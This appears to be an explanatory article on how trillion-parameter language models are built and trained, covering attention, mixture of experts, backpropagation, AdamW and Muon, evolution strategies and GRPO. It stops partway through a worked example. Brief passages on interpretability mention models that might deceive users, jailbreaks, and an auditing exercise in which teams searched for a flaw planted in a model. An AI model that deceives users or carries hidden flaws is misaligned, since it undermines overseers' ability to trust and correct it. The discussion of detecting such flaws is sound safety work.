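# Tuning trillion-parameter networks by outcomes, and the problem of reading their weights

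## What a trillion-parameter network consists of

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that the entry comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots run on these models. Programmers wrote the fairly short code that does the computing, but almost everything a model can do depends on a long list of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, which an automated training procedure sets. Several openly released models now have about a trillion parameters. Engineers can fully explain the training procedure, but people disagree about whether anyone understands the numbers it produces, partly because they use the word "understand" to mean quite different things.

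### From text to a probability

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model with 405 billion weights, is a good example because its dimensions are public and its design is simpler than that of newer models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers who expect advanced AI to end in disaster, describe its structure in *A Full Description of an LLM*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

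The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and the model stores a row of 16,384 weights for each one, or about 2.1 billion weights in total. For each token in the text, the program copies the matching row, and the copied numbers become the first activations. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, but the program computes the activations afresh from the weights and the current text. A text of 1,000 tokens produces about 16.4 million activations at this first step.

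Each position in the text has its own running list of 16,384 activations, called the residual stream. Llama has 126 layers, each made of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Each block computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Because the blocks add to the list rather than replace it, an early layer's contribution can still affect much later layers.

The weights inside the blocks are arranged in rectangular grids called matrices. When a list of activations is multiplied by a matrix, each number in the output is the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026), a guide for lay readers, describes GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI released in 2020, as 577 such grids in a fixed order. The guide leaves out one grid that deals with word order.

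Attention carries information from one position to another. At each position, weight matrices turn the residual stream into shorter lists called queries, keys and values. The program compares a query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, then mixes the corresponding values according to how well the keys match. In a small example from Yudkowsky and Soares, the query is (−1, 1, −2) and two positions have keys (1, 2, −1) and (−2, 1, 1). Multiplying entry by entry and summing gives match scores of 3 and 1. The program then applies an exponential to the scores. The example uses powers of two, which give 2³ = 8 and 2¹ = 2, so the first position gets 80% of the mixture and the second gets 20%. If their values are (0, 3, 1, 2) and (2, −2, 0, 1), the result is (0.4, 2.0, 0.8, 1.8). Another matrix converts this into a list of the full length, which the program adds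 to the residual stream. Llama does this with 128 queries per position in every layer. At the word "right", for instance, one of those queries might match keys at nearby words about direction, which would help distinguish the "right" in "right hand" from the "right" in "right answer".

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, 53,248 of them in each Llama layer, and each neuron owns three lists of weights as long as the residual stream. Call the stream *x* and the three lists *g*, *u* and *d*. The neuron's activation is

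*a* = swish(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*), where swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)),

and the neuron then adds *a* times *d* to the stream. The lists *g* and *u* thus settle when the neuron fires and how strongly, while *d* settles what it adds when it does. The swish curve stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to *z* itself for large positive ones. Engineers chose this particular formula, SwiGLU, because it did well in trials. Noam Shazeer, who proposed it in 2020, offered no explanation of why it works and credited "divine benevolence". Feed-forward blocks hold most of a model's weights: in Llama, about 330 billion of the 405 billion.

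After the last layer, one more matrix turns the list at the final position into 128,256 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total to get probabilities that sum to one. The surrounding code picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts again. Processing 1,000 tokens takes Llama about 810 trillion arithmetic operations, or roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight per token.

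### Mixture of experts, and how large the models are

Llama 3.1 uses nearly all of its weights on every token, which takes more computation as models grow. Most trillion-parameter models avoid this with a design called mixture of experts. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that the designer replaces a single feed-forward block with many alternative blocks, the experts, and adds a router that sends each token through only a few of them. The router is a small matrix of weights that scores every expert for the current activations, and only the highest-scoring experts run. Training sets the router's weights along with all the others, and no one assigns subjects to the experts.

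Ring-1T, which Inclusion AI released in October 2025, is one of the best documented of these models. Its technical report, *Every Step Evolves* (2025), gives a total of 1 trillion parameters, of which about 50 billion are active for any one token. A companion report on the base model, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), gives 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers. In 76 of the layers, each token uses 8 of 256 experts, plus one shared expert that every token passes through. These dimensions are enough to estimate how many of the weights are in each part of the network.

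| Part of the base model | Weights stored | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (76 layers) | 983 billion | 34 billion |
| Ordinary feed-forward blocks (4 layers) | 1.8 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Attention (80 layers) | about 12 billion | about 12 billion |
| Token tables at input and output | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Total | about 1,000 billion | about 51 billion |

The attention row is approximate because it was calculated by subtracting the other parts from the published 51 billion. About 98% of the weights belong to experts, and the uncertainty in the attention row doesn't change that. The model has about 40 million neurons, each with 24,576 weights of its own, and computes about 1.5 million of them for a given token. Reading a model of this kind one neuron at a time would mean examining all 40 million.

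Other developers use similar proportions. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report, describes a model with 962 billion parameters, 34.7 billion of them active, which it rounds to 1 trillion and 35 billion. The model's layers alternate between ordinary feed-forward blocks and sets of 512 experts, of which 8 run per token. Mistral (2026) lists Mistral Large 4, in general release since 5 November, at 1.05 trillion parameters with 52 billion active, plus a separate vision component of 1.6 billion. In October, Gerke's *Large 4* reported about 49 billion active parameters for the preview version.

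OpenAI and its main competitors rarely publish such figures for their leading closed models. IBM reports only a rumour that GPT-4 has two trillion parameters, and gives nothing definite for GPT-5. Detailed accounts of how a trillion-parameter model is put together therefore describe open models.

At 16 bits per weight, a trillion weights fill 2 terabytes, about as much as a large laptop drive holds. Reading one weight per second without a break would take about 31,700 years. Soares timed himself reading aloud the first 32 of Llama's weights for the token "right", to six significant digits, and took two minutes and four seconds. At that speed, a trillion weights would take more than 120,000 years. He says that even reading a full row would have taught him nothing about what "right" means in the model.

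### Two stages of training

The weights start as random numbers. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the procedure runs the model on a very large body of text (30 trillion tokens in the main phase for Microsoft's model) and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. In the second stage, outcome-based tuning, the model attempts tasks, a checker or judge scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

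Developers add intermediate steps. Inclusion AI first trained Ring-1T on worked examples of long reasoning, then tuned it on problems in mathematics, code, science and logic whose answers a program could verify, and finally on human preferences. These steps changed the values of the weights but not the layout in the table above, which Ring-1T shares with its base model.

### The claim that nobody understands the numbers

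Yudkowsky and Soares cover this in the chapter of their book called "Grown, Not Crafted", a title that also heads *Resources for Chapter 2* in the supplement. They acknowledge that AI engineers know a great deal. *Why does gradient descent matter?* distinguishes the ordinary, readable code that adjusts the weights from the weights it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an engineer may be indignant at hearing that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI because it sounds like an insult to the code, but their claim is about the weights. They write that "nobody on the face of the Earth presently knows" what the numbers in Llama's row for "right" mean.

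*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* compares our understanding of neural networks with what engineers knew about Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. It argues that they could have given the entire meaning of every number in the program, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would affect its play. It estimates that interpretability, the research field that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks, has reached less than a thousandth of that level, a figure it says was not calculated. Its second guess is that the field would have to get somewhere between 50 and 5,000 times further than it has so far before it could deal with the big problems in AI.

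One of these estimates compares today's knowledge with complete knowledge of a hand-built machine, while the other compares it with the knowledge needed for safety, which could be much less. The second also spans a factor of a hundred, and neither has a unit for measuring progress. They are best read as two informed people's impressions of a large gap. They rest on the firmer observation that no one designed the individual weights, so there is no designer to ask and no documentation to consult.

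People who build these systems agree. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, says "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Amodei also describes models as grown, an image he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. Developers set the conditions, as a gardener provides water and a trellis, but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. Amodei is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, who find it hard to see interpretability catching up at its present pace. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years it will be able to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced models, and he gives Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. He worries that AI might advance even faster.

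In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed the opposite, telling the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of these models. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later conceded, when pressed, that it was not true.

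### What "knowing what the parameters mean" can mean

Knowing a weight can mean just knowing its value and its place in the formula. In this sense, anyone can fully know every weight in an open model. For example, the first weight in Llama's row for "right" is about −0.00089, and it is the first of the 16,384 numbers that start off the residual stream wherever that token appears. Anyone can also look up which neuron a feed-forward weight belongs to, and whether the weight helps determine when that neuron fires or what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

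Researchers can only partly explain what a neuron or a group of weights does in terms a person could use. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one attempt they admired, from the independent laboratory Transluce. Researchers there recorded which texts most strongly activated each unit in a small Llama model and had a second model summarise the patterns in English. When asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, the small model answered 9.11. Several of the units most active at the time had summaries that mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

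The suppression makes this good evidence, since a summary alone could describe a unit that had no part in the mistake. It still falls well short of the Deep Blue standard. A unit that responds to dates may also respond to other things, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Most such work also explains activations, which are what the model computes on a particular text. Explaining the weights means explaining why the model computes what it does on any text. Results from October and November 2026 have since challenged the view that individual neurons are mostly unreadable.

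The most demanding kind of knowledge would let someone predict a model's behaviour from its weights. Running the model does this in a trivial sense, since the arithmetic gives the exact probabilities for the next token, but only for texts somebody has thought to try. A developer would like to inspect the weights and conclude beforehand, for example, that the model will deceive its users under certain conditions, or that no prompt will get it to give out dangerous information. Amodei writes that developers cannot meaningfully predict such behaviour, and that they learn of a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, only by finding one that works.

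There are limited exceptions. Amodei reports an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. However, they knew the model had a flaw, whereas a developer checking a newly tuned model does not know whether there is one to find.

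## How one backward pass adjusts every weight

Both stages of training change the weights the same way. The program runs the model, measures how wrong the output was, and computes how a small change to each weight would have affected that error. It then adjusts all the weights at once, each by a small amount. This is easiest to see in pretraining, because the text supplies the right answer at every position. Outcome-based tuning replaces the right answer with scores on whole attempts.

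### The loss and the gradient

If the model gave the actual next token probability *p*, the loss at that position is

loss = −log *p*,

using the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The trillion-parameter model from Microsoft AI chooses among 200,019 tokens, so with random weights and roughly even probabilities its loss would start near 12.2. The program averages the loss over a large batch of text, 134 million tokens in Microsoft's case, before it changes anything.

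Models split text into tokens differently, so researchers often compare them in bits per byte. This is the same loss in base-two logarithms, summed over a text and divided by its length in bytes. On the source code of Microsoft's training software, which the company is confident no model had trained on, Microsoft's base model reached 0.244 bits per byte and DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro reached 0.240.

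The gradient is a list of derivatives, one per weight. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If it is positive, raising the weight would raise the loss, so the program should lower the weight. The program computes these derivatives with the chain rule from calculus. If a weight affects the loss only through some intermediate number, the weight's derivative is the rate at which that number changes with the weight, multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with that number.

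### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 1.5, and multiplies its input by the first and the result by the second. The input is 2, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(output − target)², a common choice when the output is a number rather than a probability.

The forward pass gives 2 × 0.5 = 1 after the first weight and 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 after the second. The output is 0.5 too high, and the loss is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

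The backward pass starts from the loss and works towards the input:

1. The loss changes at a rate of 0.5 with the output, since the derivative of ½(output − target)² is output − target.
2. The output changes at a rate of 1 with *w*₂, because *w*₂ multiplies an intermediate value of 1. The gradient for *w*₂ is therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
3. The output changes at a rate of 1.5 with the intermediate value, because *w*₂ is 1.5. The loss therefore changes with the intermediate value at a rate of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.
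4. The intermediate value changes at a rate of 2 with *w*₁, because the input is 2. The gradient for *w*₁ is therefore 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

With a step size of 0.1, the program subtracts a tenth of each weight's gradient from that weight. The weights become 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 and 1.5 − 0.05 = 1.45. The output is now 2 × 0.35 × 1.45 = 1.015, and the loss has dropped from 0.125 to about 0.0001.

Each weight's correction depends on the value of the other weight. Weights of 0.25 and 3 would have given the same output of 1.5 and the same loss, but the gradients would have been 3 and 0.25. Weights of −0.5 and −1.5 would also have given an output of 1.5, but both gradients would have been negative, so both weights would have gone up. The error alone therefore doesn't determine how *w*₁ should change. In a large model, the correction to a weight in an early layer depends in the same way on the weights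 and activations between it and the output.

The step size also matters, because the gradient is accurate only for very small changes to the weights. A step size of 0.3 would have moved the weights to 0.05 and 1.35, giving an output of 0.135 and a loss of 0.37, three times the starting loss.

### Why a single pass is enough

A language model's backward pass begins at the scores the model gives to the tokens in its vocabulary. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token actually came next. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.5, the derivatives are −0.8 and 0.5, so the update pushes the correct token's score up and the wrong one's down. The program then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the last layer back to the token table, a procedure called backpropagation.

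Each layer reuses the derivatives already computed for the layer after it, as step 4 above reused the 0.75 from step 3, which keeps the amount of computation low. In the forward pass, the program multiplies a list of activations by each matrix once. In the backward pass, it does two multiplications of similar size for each matrix. One turns the derivatives for the matrix's outputs into derivatives for its inputs, which the earlier layers need. The other combines the output derivatives with the matrix's original inputs to give a derivative for each weight. So a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, however many weights there are.

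The alternative would be to nudge one weight at a time, run the model again and measure the change in the loss. In the small example, raising *w*₁ from 0.5 to 0.501 raises the loss by about 0.0015, which gives the same rate as before, about 1.5. But a model with a trillion weights would need about a trillion forward passes for a single update. At the published size of Microsoft's model, testing every weight on 1,000 tokens would take roughly ten times as much arithmetic as the 30-trillion-token main phase of pretraining.

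Backpropagation uses a lot of memory because the program needs the activations from the forward pass to compute the weights' derivatives. In Microsoft's training, activations took up most of the memory on the processors. Its software recomputes some of them during the backward pass instead of storing them, and can move others to the host computer's memory.

### From gradient to update

The program that turns gradients into new weights is the optimizer. The simplest one is stochastic gradient descent, which the two-weight example used:

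*w* ← *w* − η*g*

Here *g* is the weight's gradient and η is the step size, or learning rate. The method is stochastic because each gradient comes from a random sample of the training text and differs somewhat from the gradient over the full text.

Adam, a very widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Microsoft pretrained its model with a version called AdamW:

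*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η(*m̂* / (√*v̂* + ε) + λ*w*)

The average *m* smooths out differences between batches. Dividing by the square root of *v* puts the updates to different weights on a similar scale, so a weight with consistently small gradients still moves at a reasonable speed. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The λ term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. In the two-weight example, Adam's first step would move both weights by the full step size of 0.1, apart from weight decay, even though one gradient is three times the other.

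Microsoft used β₁ = 0.95, β₂ = 0.925 and a weight decay of 0.1, with less decay for attention weights and the token table. The step size rose to 0.0002 over the first 12 billion tokens and then fell gradually to 0.00002. Microsoft's engineers found that stopping there, rather than going much lower as many developers do, gave better results after reinforcement learning. They kept the weights and the running averages at 32-bit precision, which takes about 11.5 terabytes for 962 billion weights. The main phase took about 224,000 updates, with 134 million tokens per batch.

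Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each matrix of weights as a whole. Its core steps are

*M* ← μ*M* + *G*

*W* ← *W* − η orth(*M*)

where *W* is the matrix of weights, *G* the matrix of their gradients and *M* a running total in which older gradients fade at a rate set by μ. Any matrix can be broken down into independent patterns, each with its own strength, and the function orth keeps the patterns but sets all their strengths to about 1. Otherwise a few strong patterns might dominate the update.

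For example, a gradient matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) combines a pattern of strength 3, in which both inputs push in the same direction, with one of strength 1, in which they push in opposite directions. Muon sets both strengths to 1, which gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). It therefore leaves two of the four weights unchanged, although each has a gradient of 1, whereas Adam's first step would move all four by the same amount. Under Muon, the change to one weight depends on the gradients of all the others in its matrix.

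Computing the patterns exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iteration. In its simplest form, each round replaces a strength *s* with 1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The code in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) uses five rounds and μ = 0.95, and leaves the token tables and normalisation weights to Adam. Muon stores one running number per weight where Adam stores two, but it can need extra safeguards. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model trained mainly with Muon, reports that attention match scores grew during training. To control this, the model's developers rescale some of the attention weights directly after an update.

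Muon appears to work better than AdamW in small mixture-of-experts models. *LoopTitan* (2026) trained several designs on 5 billion tokens, and every design it trained with both optimizers had a lower loss under Muon. For one 12-layer design, the loss was lower by 0.024 bits per byte, far more than the variation of about 0.0005 between repeat runs with Muon.

Trillion-parameter models have no standard optimizer. Microsoft used AdamW, while *Dion3* (2026), a paper on a related optimizer that needs less computation than Muon, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI successfully used Muon at that size. *Dion3* attributes this success partly to Moonshot's model consisting almost entirely of small expert matrices, which keeps the extra multiplications manageable, and partly to the company's way of dividing the work among processors, which happened to suit Muon. The choice of optimizer depends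 on hardware and layout as well as on which one trains the model best.

### Trial and error on the weights

Backpropagation calculates a direction for each weight before any of them moves, rather than trying out changes and keeping the successful ones. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes training as a simple optimizer adjusting billions of numbers "by trial and error". That is a reasonable description of the whole process, since engineers choose step sizes and designs largely by experiment, but it is misleading for a single update.

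Some researchers do tune language models by something closer to literal trial and error, a family of methods called evolution strategies, or ES. In 2025 Qiu, Gan and colleagues, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to every weight of models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the program makes 30 copies of the model and adds a different set of random numbers to each copy's weights. It scores every copy on the same tasks and updates the original:

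θ ← θ + (α/*N*) Σ *Z*ᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the full list of weights, *N* is the number of copies, εᵢ is the random numbers for copy *i*, and α is the step size. *Z*ᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which copy *i*'s score differs from the average of all the copies, negative if the score is below average. The method needs only forward passes, so the program doesn't have to keep activations for a backward pass. It doesn't have to store the random numbers either, because it can regenerate them from a short seed.

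ES compares the scores of randomly altered copies with each other, so it can improve a model even when every copy scores worse than the original. Suppose the original solves 50% of the tasks and three copies solve 40%, 42% and 44%. The update still moves the weights towards the random changes in the third copy and away from those in the first. The common summary of ES as making random changes and keeping whatever scores better isn't quite right, because that method would reject all three copies.

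Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found this in 7-billion-parameter models. Partway through training, the share of copies that scored higher than the original fell to about zero, yet the original kept improving. With billions of weights, all the copies are almost exactly the same distance from the original, so the random changes lower their scores by about the same amount. The remaining differences in score still show which directions are better, and averaging over the copies cancels part of the random movement. Applying only the best copy's changes, scaled down, also improved the model, but more slowly.

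The procedure is very imprecise. Dailey and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit it moves in a useful one. This figure is approximately the square root of the ratio of weights to copies. For a trillion-parameter model with 30 copies, it is about 180,000.

Several groups have tested ES on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 for 950. They usually compare it with GRPO, a common method that uses gradients to tune a model on scored attempts. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two small models, and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) ran it on a somewhat larger one. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) tested ES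 without comparing it with GRPO.

| Work | Model | Accuracy before | After ES | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | – | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | – | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 20.5% | 78.6% | 74.5% |
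| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 66.8% | 54.2% |
| *Dominant-Layer ZO* | Qwen3 8B | 29.2% | 58.7% | – |

ES clearly works on this task, but its advantage over GRPO is much less certain. On the smallest model, the two groups' results for ES nearly agree, but their results for GRPO differ by 23 points, so the original comparison may have had a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation could explain the discrepancy. Across both models and four tasks, they found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points.

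The methods also score similarly on other tasks. In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged results over five base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Plain ES reached 72.1%, GRPO 73.3%, and their own version of ES, which weights problems by difficulty, 73.5%. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) tuned a 14-billion-parameter model using random changes that take less computation, and raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 13% to 30%.

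The largest model in this research has 32 billion parameters. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tuned it, along with models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, in *Beyond the Best Guess*, and counted how often at least one of several answers was correct. ES generally did better than gradient-based tuning once a model had more than one or two tries. For the largest models, Hayes and colleagues compared their results with publicly released models that others had tuned. They work at Cognizant AI Lab, which also led the original study.

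The extra movement can damage other abilities. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn and found that ES had moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose slightly to 78.3% under GRPO. But on an instruction-following test, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues saw a clearer decline on a test of everyday reasoning, and scores there kept falling after performance on the new task had stopped improving.

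ES can even train a model from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a small language model using more than a million altered copies per update. It reached 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a different small model trained by backpropagation, but took about 180 times as many processor-hours. The backpropagation model used plain stochastic gradient descent, so the comparison wasn't with the best available method.

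### What remains after an update

After each update, the program overwrites the old weights and discards the gradient. Adam's running averages briefly keep some trace of it. With Microsoft's β₁ of 0.95, a batch's contribution to the average gradient falls below 1% of its initial size within 100 updates.

Engineers could recover the lost steps by rerunning the training. Microsoft's system can repeat a pretraining run on the same hardware, software and settings so exactly that the two models match in every bit. Its saved checkpoints hold the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generators and some records of numerical scaling. They don't record what a weight does or why it has its value.

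A complete log of every gradient would explain only how training changed each weight. In the two-weight example, it would show that *w*₁ fell by 0.15 because its gradient was 1.5 and the step size was 0.1. The explanation for *w*₂, and for each of a trillion weights in a larger model, would be of the same kind: a small move in this direction was calculated to lower the loss on this batch. Weights of 0.25 and 2 would have hit the target exactly. The program stored 0.35 and 1.45 because of where the weights started and how large a step it took.

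## How good and bad attempts become weight changes

In outcome-based tuning, a checker scores the model's complete answer, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Backpropagation can't start from that score because it calculates how small changes in the weights affect a result, and a pass/fail score can't change by a small amount. If a small change to one weight raises a token's probability from 0.6000 to 0.6001, the model will almost always produce the same tokens and get the same score. Very rarely, a token will change and the score will jump from 0 to 1. The derivative of the score is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps.

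Evolution strategies avoid this problem by comparing randomly altered copies of the model. The more common approach keeps the weights fixed while the model writes, and the attempts differ because the model samples its tokens randomly.

### From a score to a gradient

Although the score of a single attempt jumps, the expected score changes smoothly. If a small change to the weights raises the chance of a correct answer from 37.5% to 37.6%, the expected score rises by 0.001. Write *P*(*y*) for the probability that the model produces the attempt *y*, and *R*(*y*) for the score of that attempt. The expected score is

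*J* = Σ *P*(*y*) *R*(*y*),

where the sum covers every text the model could write. The weights affect the probabilities but not the scores, so the gradient is

∇*J* = Σ *R*(*y*) ∇*P*(*y*),

where ∇ means the gradient of whatever follows it. There are far too many possible texts to add up. However, the derivative of log *P* is the derivative of *P* divided by *P*, so ∇*P* equals *P* ∇log *P*, and

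∇*J* = Σ *P*(*y*) *R*(*y*) ∇log *P*(*y*).

Each text now counts in proportion to its probability, so the sum is an average over the model's own attempts, which a program can estimate from a small sample. The score appears only as a multiplier, so nobody has to differentiate it.

The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

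log *P*(*y*) = Σₜ log *P*(*y*ₜ | the task and all earlier tokens).

The program therefore raises the log-probability of every sampled token in proportion to the attempt's score. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that each token's derivative is multiplied by the score. A correct token with a probability of 0.2 gets a derivative of −0.8 in pretraining, so a sampled token with that probability gets −0.8 times the score.

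Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of methods REINFORCE and proved that the average update points in a direction that increases the expected score. A single update can still point the wrong way because it depends on a few random attempts. Williams also covered tasks where one score arrives at the end of a series of steps. For these, the program adds up the gradients from all the steps and multiplies the total by the final score. This is how the method applies to a language model that writes thousands of tokens before anyone checks the answer.

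### Subtracting a baseline

With scores of 1 and 0, this method makes correct attempts more likely and ignores wrong ones. Developers usually subtract a baseline *b* from every score first, so that an attempt counts by how much better or worse it did than expected. The difference is the advantage. As long as *b* doesn't depend on the attempt, it has no effect on the average gradient, because its contribution is

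Σ *P*(*y*) *b* ∇log *P*(*y*) = *b* Σ ∇*P*(*y*) = *b* ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so any weight change that raises some probabilities must lower others by the same total.

The baseline does affect the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a model has one logit for each of two methods, A and B, and picks either with equal probability. A always scores 101 and B always scores 100. For a sampled attempt, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to A's logit is 0.5 if the model chose A and −0.5 if it chose B. Without a baseline, this derivative is multiplied by the score, so a single attempt gives an estimate of either +50.5 or −50. These average to the correct gradient, 0.25, but estimating it accurately would take a great many attempts. With a baseline of 100.5, the advantages (score minus baseline) are +0.5 and −0.5, and every attempt gives exactly 0.25.

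Williams suggested using a running average of past scores as the baseline. He had no mathematical reason to prefer one baseline over another, but he reported that people generally believed comparing scores with an expected score worked better.

### PPO and GRPO

A single average of past scores is a poor baseline when tasks vary in difficulty. A correct answer should count for much more on a problem the model nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. Proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017) trains a second network, called a value model, to predict the score from the task and the tokens so far. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the value model is typically about as large as the model being tuned, so it takes substantial extra memory and computing. Making its predictions accurate at every token can also be hard, because usually only the last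 token gets a score.

PPO's other main feature is a limit on how far the program pushes any one token. Sampling attempts is expensive, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the model's probabilities differ from those it had when it wrote the attempts. PPO keeps track of the ratio

*r* = current probability of the token / its probability at sampling time

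and maximises, for a token with advantage *A*,

min( *rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A* ).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside its range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the token started at a probability of 0.5. If its advantage is positive, further increases add nothing to the objective once the probability passes 0.6. If its advantage is negative, further decreases add nothing once the probability falls below 0.4. Because of the min, a token with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen still gets the full upward push. One large step can still carry the probability well past 0.6 before clipping takes effect. On the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the same as in REINFORCE.

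*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It samples several attempts at the same task and uses their average score as the baseline:

1. For each task in the batch, the model writes a group of *G* attempts.
2. A checker, reward model or judge gives each attempt a score *R*ᵢ.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation: *A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean) / std.
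4. Every token of attempt *i* gets the advantage *A*ᵢ.
5. The program computes the gradient of the objective below by backpropagation, and the optimizer moves the weights to increase it.
6. After one or more updates, the updated model writes new attempts.

The original objective is

(1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/|*y*ᵢ|) Σₜ [ min( *r*ᵢₜ*A*ᵢ, clip(*r*ᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ ) − β KLᵢₜ ],

where |*y*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt *i*. The KL term penalises the model for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of itself, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

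The group mean includes the attempt's own score, which breaks the rule that the baseline must not depend on the attempt. This is harmless because it only scales the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the mean of a group of *G* attempts gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the other attempts and multiplying by (*G* − 1)/*G*. For eight attempts, the update is 7/8 as large. Some developers subtract the mean of the others directly, a method called RLOO.

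*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 144,000 mathematics questions and 64 attempts per question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The program made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. *Every Step Evolves* describes updates to a trillion-parameter model based on 480 tasks with 8 attempts each, 3,840 in total. Microsoft AI used 128 attempts per task.

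### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and three are correct. The mean score is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. The advantages are

correct: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.291

wrong: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.775

The three positive advantages and the five negative ones sum to zero. Each correct attempt gets a stronger push than each wrong one because there are fewer correct attempts.

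Now suppose that the model chose between two methods early in each attempt, with a probability of 50% for each. Four attempts used method A, and three of them were correct. Four used method B, and none was correct. The advantages of the A attempts add up to 3 × 1.291 − 0.775 = 3.098, and those of the B attempts to 4 × −0.775 = −3.098. As in the earlier example, an A attempt has a derivative of 0.5 on A's logit and a B attempt has a derivative of −0.5. Averaged over the eight attempts, the gradient on A's logit is

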